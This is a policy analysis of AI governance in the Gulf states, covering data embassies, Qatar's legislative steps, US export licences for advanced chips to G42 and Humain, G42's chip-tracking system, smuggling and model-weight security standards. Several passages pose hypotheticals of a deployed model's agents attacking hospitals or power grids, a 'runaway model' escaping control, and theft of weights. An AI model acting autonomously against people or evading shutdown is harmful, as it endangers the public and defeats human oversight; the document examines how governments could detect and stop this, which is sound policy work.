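Data embassies suit stored records, such as a copy of Estonia's land register kept in Luxembourg, because the records are unlikely to hurt anyone in the host country. An AI model can act outside the data centre, so it matters much more who is allowed to stop it.

Suppose the draft became law, an American company ran a model in a Saudi data centre under American law, and the model's agents began breaking into hospital computer systems in Egypt. The company would be the first to answer for this, because it developed and operated the model. American authorities could order it to stop, but the machines would be thousands of miles away. Saudi staff could cut the power within minutes, but their government would have agreed to let American law govern the centre. Egypt, where the victims were, would have no direct control over the company or the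 machines.

The kingdom would probably keep some right to step in, because the draft refers to protecting its "safety, national security, and sovereignty", according to Reed Smith. Saudi officials could invoke that wording if the agents were attacking a hospital in Jeddah, but it would be harder to apply to an attack on one in Cairo. The centre's privileges would last for an agreed period or up to 120 days, depending on its type, probably to allow for winding down after an arrangement ends. That would give a customer time to move its files, but it would be far too long if the customer's model were attacking someone.

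CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) warned companies that their home laws might conflict with Saudi national interests. Saudi Arabia and a company's home government could avoid much of the problem by agreeing in advance who may suspend a service, on what evidence, and whom the operator must call.

An American model might face stricter rules under foreign law in a data embassy than under Saudi guidance, because California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The danger is greater if the company comes from a country with no rules on frontier models, because then both governments might not require anyone to test the model.

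### Qatar's early steps towards a law

Qatar's AI guidelines cover human oversight, security and risk management, but they are not binding, according to Al Ansari Associate, a law firm. The country's cybersecurity agency has separate guidelines on using AI securely, which deal with privacy violations, bias and security weaknesses, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025). The communications ministry has also consulted the public on a draft National AI Policy, according to Mondaq's *Ministry of Communications and Information Technology launches public consultation*.

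The Shura Council, Qatar's legislature, debated AI governance on 27 April 2026. Members raised bias, privacy, intellectual property and legal liability, then sent the question of an AI law to the Health, General Services and Environment Committee for a report, according to Middle East AI News' *Qatar's Shura Council mulls next steps for future AI legislation*. If a law follows, it will probably concentrate on the subjects members raised. Liability rules could still affect dangerous models, because a company that must pay for the damage its model causes has a reason to test it.

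### No known Gulf safety institute or network member

None of the three states is known to have an AI safety institute. *A Strategic AI Safety Imperative*, a paper from the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai, proposed one for the UAE in July 2025, arguing that the country had a "critical gap" between its AI investments and its role in AI security. The school wanted the institute to work on advanced AI security, verification methods and international coordination. The government announced its new AI authority eleven months later, but Morgan Lewis does not list testing frontier models among the authority's functions.

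No Gulf state belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the renamed network of safety institutes. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute (2026), Britain's testing body. The Gulf states' absence from the leaders' group in Seoul may partly explain this, but Kenya was not in that group either. Kenya's membership suggests that a country doesn't need its own frontier developer to take part. It is unclear whether any Gulf government has asked to join.

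No Gulf government is known to have tested a frontier model with a foreign institute or laboratory, either. In the nearest project, ADIA Lab, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology are building a test environment for groups of AI agents, which may behave in ways that tests of a single agent would miss, according to Middle East AI News' *ADIA-LIST alliance tackles multi-agent AI risks*. This safety research is useful and could give Abu Dhabi some people who know how to evaluate agents. A partnership between governments would go further. Britain and Canada, for example, agreed in October 2026 to share information on frontier risks and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

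A Gulf institute could start testing models without a law. Britain's institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, yet it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). But voluntary access can be withdrawn. The Trump administration asked American developers not to give Britain's institute new models before release and has since reversed that decision, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cited the Telegraph. If Washington was willing to restrict Britain's access, Abu Dhabi could hardly count on early access to OpenAI's models. It could start with models from G42, TII and MBZUAI, which it can test without a foreign government's permission.

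### Can a centralised state act without a statute?

A defender of the Gulf governments could reasonably argue that looking for statutes misses how these states work. Albous and colleagues contrast the top-down directives that drive Gulf policy with the competition between interest groups in Western democracies. Sheikh Tahnoon could tell G42 to cancel a launch without consulting a parliament, and the Saudi crown prince chairs the sovereign fund that owns 51% of Humain. The UAE Cabinet can also move quickly. In May 2026 it approved a framework for AI agents across the federal government and a programme to train 80,000 employees, according to GovCon Exec.

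A ruler's power to stop a model would probably be enough in an obvious emergency at a local company. Noticing the emergency is harder. A ruler can act only after somebody has tested the model, recognised the danger and reported it, and an engineer at G42 would be reporting it to the people who own the product.

Foreign tenants are harder to deal with. If Emirati officials cut off an OpenAI cluster, they would risk a dispute with the country that supplies their chips, and without an agreed procedure they might hesitate for days. A written rule would make the decision easier, because the company would have accepted it before moving in.

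The UAE's record on data protection is evidence against the idea that central control makes written powers unnecessary, although its rulers may care less about privacy than about preventing a catastrophe. The federal privacy law came into force in January 2022, but by June 2026 the government still had not issued the regulations needed to apply it, and no regulator had clear responsibility for private companies. Meanwhile, the data commissioners in the financial free zones of Dubai and Abu Dhabi, which have their own rules, were issuing decisions and penalties, according to Morgan Lewis. Enforcement therefore went ahead only where a regulator had written powers.

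The best evidence for the defenders' view would be an order from a Gulf government telling a developer to delay or withhold a model for safety reasons. No such order is known, though one might well be secret. A published emergency plan naming the officials who can shut down a cluster would also help, as would a clause in tenants' contracts letting the host suspend a tenant. Governments could also hold a drill in which they tell a data centre's night shift that a customer's agents have started attacking a power grid, then time how long it takes someone with authority to cut the agents off.

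## What conditions does the United States attach to advanced chips in the Gulf?

The United States mainly requires that advanced AI chips in the Gulf stay with approved users and out of Chinese hands. In the UAE, government agencies, G42 and eight American companies can now import the chips without a licence. G42 will lose this permission on 6 April 2027 unless it becomes an American company or wins a new approval. Saudi Arabia's Humain has approval to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 top Nvidia chips. Washington has disclosed who may receive chips, and sometimes how many, but very little about the security conditions.

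| Agreement | Public | Only reported | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, April 2024 | $1.5 billion investment; subjects of the assurance agreement | Removal of Huawei equipment; Microsoft's audit rights | Text of the assurance agreement |
| US–UAE partnership, May 2025 | 5 GW campus; audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments | Up to 500,000 chips a year | Audit standards and results |
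| Approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each | Nothing further on the conditions | The security and reporting requirements |
| US rule on the UAE, July 2026 | List of approved users; G42's expiry date | Talks on selling most of G42 to American companies | Any security terms that still bind G42 |

### How a chip licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the licensing system. Normally the seller applies, naming the chips, the company that will receive them and the end users. Other departments, including State and Defense, can review the application. BIS can refuse it or approve it, with or without conditions such as a limit on the number of chips or a requirement to report their location. A company that breaks the conditions risks fines, prosecution and losing access to American technology.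 US law generally keeps individual licences confidential, which is one reason outsiders know so little about the conditions on chips sent to the Gulf.

The most advanced chips formally need a licence worldwide, but BIS enforces this requirement only in certain groups of countries, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the rule that changed the UAE's status in July 2026. BIS also enforces it against any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company operates. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi therefore needs a licence whatever the UAE's status.

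In October 2023, the Commerce Department extended its chip controls from China to more than 40 other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, because officials feared that Chinese companies would get chips through these countries. It still allowed sales to the Gulf, but each large purchase now needed the US government's permission, and American officials could ask for something in return.

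### Microsoft's investment in G42, April 2024

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. Microsoft (2024) presented the partnership as a way to bring AI to emerging markets, but the deal also addressed Washington's worries about G42's Chinese suppliers. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that G42 removed Huawei equipment from its operations and moved work onto Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft took a seat on G42's board and gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology.

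The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, developed in consultation with both governments. The UAE Embassy describes the agreement's standards as binding and says US lawmakers and national security officials helped shape them. The agreement covers export controls and "responsible AI", among other subjects. Neither company appears to have published the text, so it is unclear how often Microsoft may inspect G42 or what happens if it finds a breach.

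Removing Huawei equipment was a real sacrifice for G42, and outsiders can partly check that it happened. The audit rights are harder to judge because Microsoft, the auditor, has mixed incentives. A scandal over diverted chips would badly damage Microsoft's standing in Washington, but Microsoft also owns part of G42 and profits if G42 grows.

### The AI Diffusion Rule, January to May 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration issued a more systematic set of controls, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It put countries in three tiers: those that could receive unlimited chips, those with a cap, and "countries of concern" that could receive none. The UAE was in the middle tier, according to a minority staff report from the Senate Banking Committee. The cap was roughly 50,000 top-end chips per country over three years, with extra allowances for approved companies.

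The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a level that few if any models had reached by then. Developers would have needed a licence to send these weights to much of the world, including the Gulf. OpenAI has to keep a copy of a model's weights in Abu Dhabi to serve customers from there, so it might have needed permission for the weights as well as the chips.

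The Trump administration announced the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before most of it was due to take effect. Democratic staff critical of the decision estimated in the Senate report that the UAE could now receive three or four times as many chips as before. As far as is known, no general control on model weights has replaced the one in the rule. The June 2026 order restricting foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models applied only to that company.

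### The May 2025 partnership and the first licences

Within days of the withdrawal, President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the two governments announced the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. Its two main parts were the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi and Emirati investment in US digital infrastructure. G42's partners in the campus were OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

The UAE's ambassador in Washington gave the fullest public account of the security terms in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025). He wrote that approved Emirati organisations would follow extensive physical and cybersecurity protocols, with regular audits, third-party validation and "active oversight by both nations' governments". He did not say who would conduct the audits and how often, or whether anyone would publish the findings.

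TNW puts the number at up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, about ten times what the Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed over three years. That figure was a ceiling, and each shipment still needed a licence.

Washington granted the first licences to send chips to the UAE in October 2025. They covered billions of dollars' worth of sales, but only Oracle and other American firms benefited, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. The approval came after the UAE agreed to make reciprocal investments in the United States, so investment was in effect one of the conditions. G42 was still in long negotiations with the Commerce Department over its own applications. The company argued that it had built its security to "meet and exceed" what a licence would require.

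### The November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain

On 19 November 2025, the US approved G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, Nvidia's most advanced product at the time. G42's allowance was 7% of the reported annual ceiling for the whole UAE.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* describes the conditions in two sentences. G42 and Humain had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. "Engaging" may mean that officials were still working out the details when they announced the approvals. It is also unclear whether the two companies accepted the same terms. G42 had spent more than a year showing American officials how it would protect chips, while Humain was six months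 old.

Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, places the sales within a policy of "Compute Diplomacy" that took shape during Trump's Gulf visit. This fits the Commerce Department's explanation that the approvals would promote American dominance in AI. Officials were weighing the risk of diversion against the benefit of having the Gulf build on American rather than Chinese technology.

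### How G42 controls access to its American chips

G42 says it developed its compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, under the guidance of both governments and drew on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. The company has published the system's main elements but not the detailed procedures.

When American AI servers reach Abu Dhabi, G42 puts them in a restricted area, separate from systems that don't need the same protection. Employees must pass a screening and get specific authorisation before they can enter the area or log in. Before a customer can use the chips, G42 must establish that its licence authorises the use. The system monitors and logs activity on the servers so that auditors can later check who used them. Under the terms Al Otaiba described, outside validators and officials from both governments would also review the controls.

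American suppliers help run the system. According to a joint announcement by Cisco and G42, Cisco is the system's "technology integrator" and is to connect and secure a G42 cluster that uses chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. Cisco engineers might notice if equipment disappeared or someone rerouted a connection. But Cisco also sells G42 the equipment, so it isn't a fully independent check.

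#### The Common Operating Picture

In February 2026 G42 announced a second layer, the Common Operating Picture, which is meant to let American officials monitor regulated chips without waiting for an audit. It would verify where each chip is, who physically controls it, and whether its use is authorised. G42 also intends to use cryptography to track computing work down to individual tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. If a cluster that G42 had reserved for a local bank processed a hundred times more tokens than usual, the record should show the increase.

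How much of this already works is uncertain. G42 said in February that it intended to build the system. On 6 April the US State Department called the Regulated Technology Environment "already operational" but said G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the Common Operating Picture, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). In July the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, Almheiri (2026), wrote in *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* that the system "gives" American partners continuous visibility, but the UAE Embassy calls it a pilot. The basic access controls were therefore probably running by spring 2026, while the live tracking was probably still incomplete.

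Jacob Helberg of the US State Department has called the Common Operating Picture "a voluntary framework". G42 could presumably abandon it without breaking a licence, but it has good reason not to, because it needs the US government to keep renewing its access to chips.

The system's weakest point is probably customer screening. Cryptography can make usage records very hard to alter, but it cannot show that a customer is who it claims to be. If a Chinese company rented chips through a newly registered firm in Dubai, the log might record every token under the wrong name. G42 would have to investigate who owned the firm and where its money came from, and it has not published how it does this. It also hasn't said whether American officials could see what customers do with the chips or only which customers use them.

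### Deliveries and the July 2026 rule

The first advanced chips for G42's side of the partnership reached the UAE in May 2026. Emirati officials said more were on the way but did not say how many had arrived. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had said in January that the first deliveries would bring the first 200 MW of the Stargate cluster online.

On 10 July BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* describes as the group with the most favourable treatment. BIS kept the licence requirement for chips in the UAE but exempted a short list of users. The law firm corrected press reports that chips had become licence-free for the whole country.

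| Recipient in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced chips? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | No | Expires on 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No | No expiry date |
| MGX, the Abu Dhabi technology investor | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
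| Other companies | Yes | May apply to join the list |

The exemption applies only if the company receiving the chips and all the end users are on the list. G42 could not buy servers without a licence and pass them to a local telecoms company that lacked approval. BIS did not address cloud customers in the rule, so it is less clear how the exemption applies to a start-up that rents computing time from G42 and never receives the hardware. TII's status is also uncertain. It belongs to an Abu Dhabi government body, so BIS might treat it as a government agency or as a grantee.

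Other companies can ask BIS for approval, and the commerce secretary is supposed to decide within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The secretary does not have to consult the Defense Department, which normally has a say in licence applications. BIS will consider an applicant's ability to comply and its track record, but Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the process "undefined". BIS expects the rule as a whole to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year, though a single application can cover thousands of chips.

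The July rule may also have weakened the November conditions. BIS can use a licence to require a company to guard a building or report on its customers, but it cannot attach new conditions this way if the company no longer needs a licence. G42's entry in the Federal Register contains no limit on the number of chips, no security standard and no duty to report. The November terms presumably still apply to chips that G42 bought under that approval, and the two governments may have privately agreed on similar terms for later shipments. BIS's separate bans on dangerous end uses and blacklisted customers still apply, even to approved companies, and it has an export control officer in the UAE.

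BIS had reasons beyond good security for giving the UAE a better status. It credited the country with helping American interests in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, and cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. The UAE had also been a Major Defense Partner since September 2024, a designation that only India shared at the time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

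Some Democrats in Congress suspect that a business deal with the Trump family influenced the chip approvals. At a hearing in February 2026, they pointed out that a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, had bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency venture, months before the approvals. Helberg rejected the suggestion that the two were linked, saying that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. According to TNW, nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. Even if nothing improper happened, the approvals are only moderate evidence that G42's security is good, because Washington had several other reasons to grant them.

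### G42's deadline in April 2027

BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply for approval again, but it did not define the phrase in the rule. The majority sale that G42 has discussed would qualify, as would a new company established in the United States, according to a Bloomberg report that TNW summarises. G42 declined to comment on the talks. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own parts of G42, so American investment alone was evidently not enough.

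US officials could punish poor compliance simply by letting G42's permission lapse at the deadline, which would end licence-free shipments to the company without a revocation. Chips already running in Abu Dhabi would be harder to deal with, and BIS has not explained what would happen to them. The deadline is awkward for G42 because the campus it is building will take years to fill, and it can count on licence-free chips for less than a year.

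### Pax Silica and the UAE's verification proposal

Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, began in December 2025. Qatar signed its declaration on 12 January 2026, and the UAE signed two days later. By the summer the group had 24 countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Bean reports complaints that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but considers it the best-placed group of its kind.

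Saeed Al Hajeri, the Emirati minister who signed, expected Pax Silica membership to speed up US security reviews of Emirati investments, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals*. Qatar's trade minister, Ahmed Al Sayed, described new opportunities in semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and AI, Gulf Times reported. He also said the state-backed company Qai would meet the highest standards of "safety, governance, and technological security", but did not specify them.

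Joining Pax Silica does not entitle a country to chips. The UAE still needed the July rule six months after signing, and no similar rule for Qatar is known.

At the group's second summit in June 2026, the UAE and Qatar signed the pro-growth statement on AI, and the UAE proposed a shared platform to verify where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Middle East AI News links this proposal to a system that G42 announced in February and offered to other members as a "replicable blueprint". Helberg had already told Congress that the system might spread across the coalition.

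It is unclear whether any other government has accepted the idea. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026) lists the delegation's meetings with 11 other members or their governments but does not mention the proposal. Norway or Japan would have little reason to join, because their companies can already buy the chips without a licence and joining would mean agreeing to surveillance. The platform would make more sense for Qatar, which could offer the same assurances as the UAE without building its own system. G42 would also benefit if other countries adopted its design.

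### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on 15 November 2026. The UAE and Qatar were the only Gulf signatories. The others were the United States, Britain, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Combs reported that the aim was to protect sensitive technology from unauthorised transfer or misuse.

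The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Sensitive technology includes goods, software and know-how that could give a hostile buyer a military or intelligence advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, communications systems and energy networks. An AI chip in Abu Dhabi would presumably count as sensitive technology, and the power lines to its data centre as critical infrastructure.

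They also called for stronger enforcement of each country's own rules against "undue access, influence or control". For the UAE, this could mean prosecuting a local dealer who resold restricted chips, instead of leaving the case to American investigators. The declaration proposes five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. The security and resilience group would be a natural place to discuss the UAE's verification platform.

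As far as the published accounts show, the declaration sets no chip quotas or security standards for data centres. It imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), and does not name China. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out that it leaves open how the governments will carry out their promises and how the results will be judged. The signatories call AI "Super Intelligence", but their concerns were theft, disruption and dependence on hostile suppliers, not machines that escape human control.

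### Where this leaves Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia has fewer formal ties to the American system. In January 2026 Helberg said talks on its joining Pax Silica were in the "early stages", and The National did not list it as a member in June. Saudi Arabia was also not a San Francisco signatory, but neither were most Pax Silica members.

The July rule did not change Saudi Arabia's status, so Humain and its American partners presumably still need licences. Humain's approval was for the same number of chips as G42's first deliveries, which G42 expected to support about 200 MW. Humain is aiming for 3 GW by 2030, so it will need many more licences. The Commerce Department said in November 2025 that it would keep supporting exports of American AI technology to the kingdom, but Humain has less certainty than G42 about who can receive chips and on what terms. It is unclear whether Humain has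 promised to avoid Chinese equipment, to let American officials inspect its data centres, or to build anything like G42's tracking system.

Even less is known about Qatar. Qai would need American licences for the most advanced chips it is installing, but the number of chips and the terms of any licence are unclear. Qatar has the diplomatic ties that Saudi Arabia lacks, but no large public chip approval like Saudi Arabia's.

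## Do the chip conditions address frontier AI risk or only diversion to China?

The published conditions on American chips in the Gulf are mainly about China. They restrict physical diversion of the chips and remote access to them. They give some protection against the theft of model weights, but do very little about an approved customer who builds a dangerous model, and almost nothing about loss of control. No published condition requires anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities, report an alarming result or pause training. But some terms are secret, and at least one Saudi licence included controls on AI models.

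| Danger | Known conditions | How much they help | What secrecy hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips moved to China | Licences or a list of approved users; checks on where chips are | A lot, if somebody carries out the checks | Inspection results |
| Remote use by forbidden customers | Licence rules for Chinese-owned firms; customer screening; usage logs | A fair amount, but a front company might get through | How G42 screens customers; which limits survived the July 2026 rule |
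| Theft of model weights | Restricted areas, screened staff, separate systems | Somewhat | How capable an attacker G42 must be able to stop |
| Misuse by approved customers | A ban on knowingly supplying weapons programmes; "responsible AI" terms between Microsoft and G42 | Very little | The Microsoft–G42 text; controls on models in individual licences |
| Loss of control | None | Only by accident, if usage logs or network barriers expose a runaway model | Any shutdown procedure |

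### What the secret terms might cover

When the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 and Humain in November 2025, people familiar with the deals told Bloomberg that the wider agreements included terms against diversion to foreign adversaries. They declined to describe the security conditions on the chips themselves, according to a story in The Edge Singapore.

The best clue to what a licence can contain comes from KAUST, the Saudi research university. According to Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026), the export licence for its Shaheen III supercomputer, the fastest in the Middle East, required KAUST to control AI models, screen end uses and govern data. KAUST adapted a review committee it had run since 2009 to meet these requirements.

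"Model controls" probably concern who may use a trained model and where its weights may go, since the consultancy is mostly worried about foreign adversaries exploiting American technology. The term could instead mean checking whether a biology model might help someone design a pathogen, but this is less likely. The consultancy does recommend that operators limit what a system may produce and govern AI agents that pursue complex goals, which is closer to frontier safety, though it says nobody has yet solved the problem of controlling agents.

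Alvarez & Marsal discloses that it is the Commerce-approved security consultant for the KAUST machine and that its staff helped design G42's compliance system while at another firm, so it has a reason to praise both.

### If a tenant's model could help make a biological weapon

Suppose OpenAI trains a model on American chips in Abu Dhabi, and its testers find the model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The US government has already approved OpenAI to receive chips there.

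| Rule | Must anyone report the result? | Must anything pause? | Must safeguards get stronger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 US rule | No | No | No |
| US ban on supplying weapons programmes | No | Only sales to a buyer known to be making weapons | No |
| G42's chip-tracking system | No | No | No |
| G42's safety framework | No, because the model isn't G42's | No | No |
| OpenAI's own framework | Yes, inside the company | Release, until safeguards are ready | Yes |
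| California's Senate Bill 53 | Yes, as a public summary at release | Only if OpenAI's framework requires it | Only if OpenAI's framework requires it |
| Secret US terms | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The American ban on supplying weapons programmes, which seems the most relevant of the chip rules, would not apply to OpenAI's data centre even after a worrying test result, because OpenAI is not making a weapon. According to the Federal Register notice of the July rule, approved companies remain subject to Part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts sales that the exporter knows will help somebody make biological weapons. This would stop Nvidia from supplying a weapons laboratory.

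The July rule also loosened some older controls. BIS, the export control bureau, removed the UAE from the group of countries it treats as a concern for chemical and biological weapons. Exporters can now use more licence exceptions to ship items to the UAE that BIS controls because of such weapons.

G42's tracking system would show an approved customer using approved chips. Nothing in the record would look wrong.

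OpenAI's own framework would provide most of the protection. The model would reach the framework's "High" threshold for biology, so OpenAI would need adequate safeguards before release. California's law requires OpenAI to follow that framework, and it should apply even though the chips are abroad, because it regulates the developer. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company of OpenAI's size.

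Washington could also step in without using the chip conditions. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic could not reliably tell its customers' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone the same day. By July it had begun restoring access for vetted users, and the order was in litigation. Alvarez & Marsal cites the episode as a reason for Gulf operators to run AI on their own secure servers, where an order to an American provider can't cut them off. But a model on those servers would also be harder to recall, which is a drawback for anyone worried about its use in making a biological weapon.

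A licensed tenant with no safety framework, from a country with no law on frontier models, would face none of these checks. No known American condition would require it to tell anyone about the test or stop it from publishing the weights, unless its licence contains a secret term on dangerous models.

### The smuggling evidence

Smuggling is a large problem, so it is reasonable for the conditions to focus on it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had moved chips with the combined computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s to mainland China by the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the smuggling, but the median estimate was 660,000, about a third of China's total AI computing power.

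In March 2026 American prosecutors charged people linked to a major server manufacturer with diverting $2.5 billion of AI servers. They alleged that the group assembled the machines in the United States, sent them to intermediaries in Southeast Asia, and repackaged them there for Chinese buyers.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had not acknowledged this before. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

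The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, was also concerned about remote access. According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), he cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand without moving them. One focus of the hearing was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. American and Singaporean authorities have investigated whether it helped Chinese users get chips through regional subsidiaries and cloud services.

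Scott's opening statement didn't mention the Gulf, and the best-documented diversion routes run through Southeast Asia. This is mildly encouraging for the Gulf's controls, but they have barely been tested. Only a first batch of chips had reached G42 before the July rule, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The Megaspeed case is also a warning for G42, because a dishonest cloud customer is harder to detect than a missing server.

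### Critics and defenders mostly argue about China

*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, the most detailed criticism of the July rule, argues that Washington gave up its control over computing power for very little. The US had limited Chinese remote access through export licences, so those limits disappeared for companies that no longer need a licence. American officials also have less visibility and legal authority if somebody tries to steal model weights in the Gulf. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return, though G42 would come under closer American oversight if it became a US company.

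The legal point is strong, but G42's approval expires in April 2027, which gives it a reason to keep acting as if the old limits applied. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud subsidiary Core42, called some of the commentary on the rule "inaccurate" and said the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the July rule and asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify about it, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). She may soon be able to question him. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

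Warren also wants to "rein in unlimited development" of AI, but at the December hearing she treated that as a separate issue from chip controls. She said that Americans opposed letting China's military use American AI, whatever they thought about regulating it. If a senator who favours strict AI rules doesn't present chip controls as one of them, the officials who wrote the Gulf terms are unlikely to have intended those terms as such rules.

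Defenders of the deals also talk mainly about competition. Soliman calls the Gulf approvals a "plug-and-play" framework that could connect East Africa, South Asia and the rest of the Gulf to American AI before they choose Chinese technology. If other countries copy the framework, their deals will also lack safety tests. The more cautious *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds a possible lasting advantage for the United States but also significant gaps in governance and oversight.

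Brad Smith, president of Microsoft, which owns part of G42, is one of the few defenders to have mentioned safety. In a statement quoted by the UAE Embassy, he promised "world-leading standards for safe, trusted, and responsible AI". He did not say whether the standards included tests for dangerous capabilities.

The Trump administration has also allowed exports to China of the H200, a less powerful Nvidia chip. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told The National (2026) that it was hard to see how officials could approve the sales when the buyers had ties to Chinese security services. The administration therefore aims to sell American technology as well as to deny China computing power, and neither aim requires assessing what a model can do.

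### Can keeping chips from China reduce catastrophic risk?

Restricting access to chips could address frontier AI risk, because computing power limits how much anyone can do with a dangerous model. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist, makes a version of this argument in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. He says that even if everyone had software as capable as a person, the number of copies each country could run would depend on its chips. Keeping chips from a reckless developer would therefore limit the damage that developer could do.

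But this helps only if the developers who receive the chips are more careful than those who don't. The conditions select customers by nationality and ownership, not by how they test their models. An American start-up that has never tested its models for biological risks can get approval to use chips in Abu Dhabi, while a Chinese company that tests its models very well needs a licence it is unlikely to get. Three Chinese companies missed the deadline for publishing the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul, but so did TII of Abu Dhabi.

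### How secure must model weights be?

Security against model theft is much easier to justify as a frontier safety measure. A developer cannot recall a stolen model, just as it cannot recall an open-weight one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary with stolen weights could remove the safeguards and distribute the unrestricted model widely.

In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published the standard scale for this kind of security. It is separate from the levels in G42's framework.

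| Security level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal insiders |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by the leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Some of those states' top-priority operations |

*Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 ways to attack model weights and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-authored the report. Washington has not disclosed which of the report's security levels, if any, a Gulf data centre must reach.

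The highest security level goes far beyond ordinary practice. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) plans for attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. It would keep a model's weights in a "weight enclave", a small group of machines on a network with no outside connection, and physically limit how fast data can leave it. At a limit of one megabit a second, copying one terabyte of weights would take about three months.

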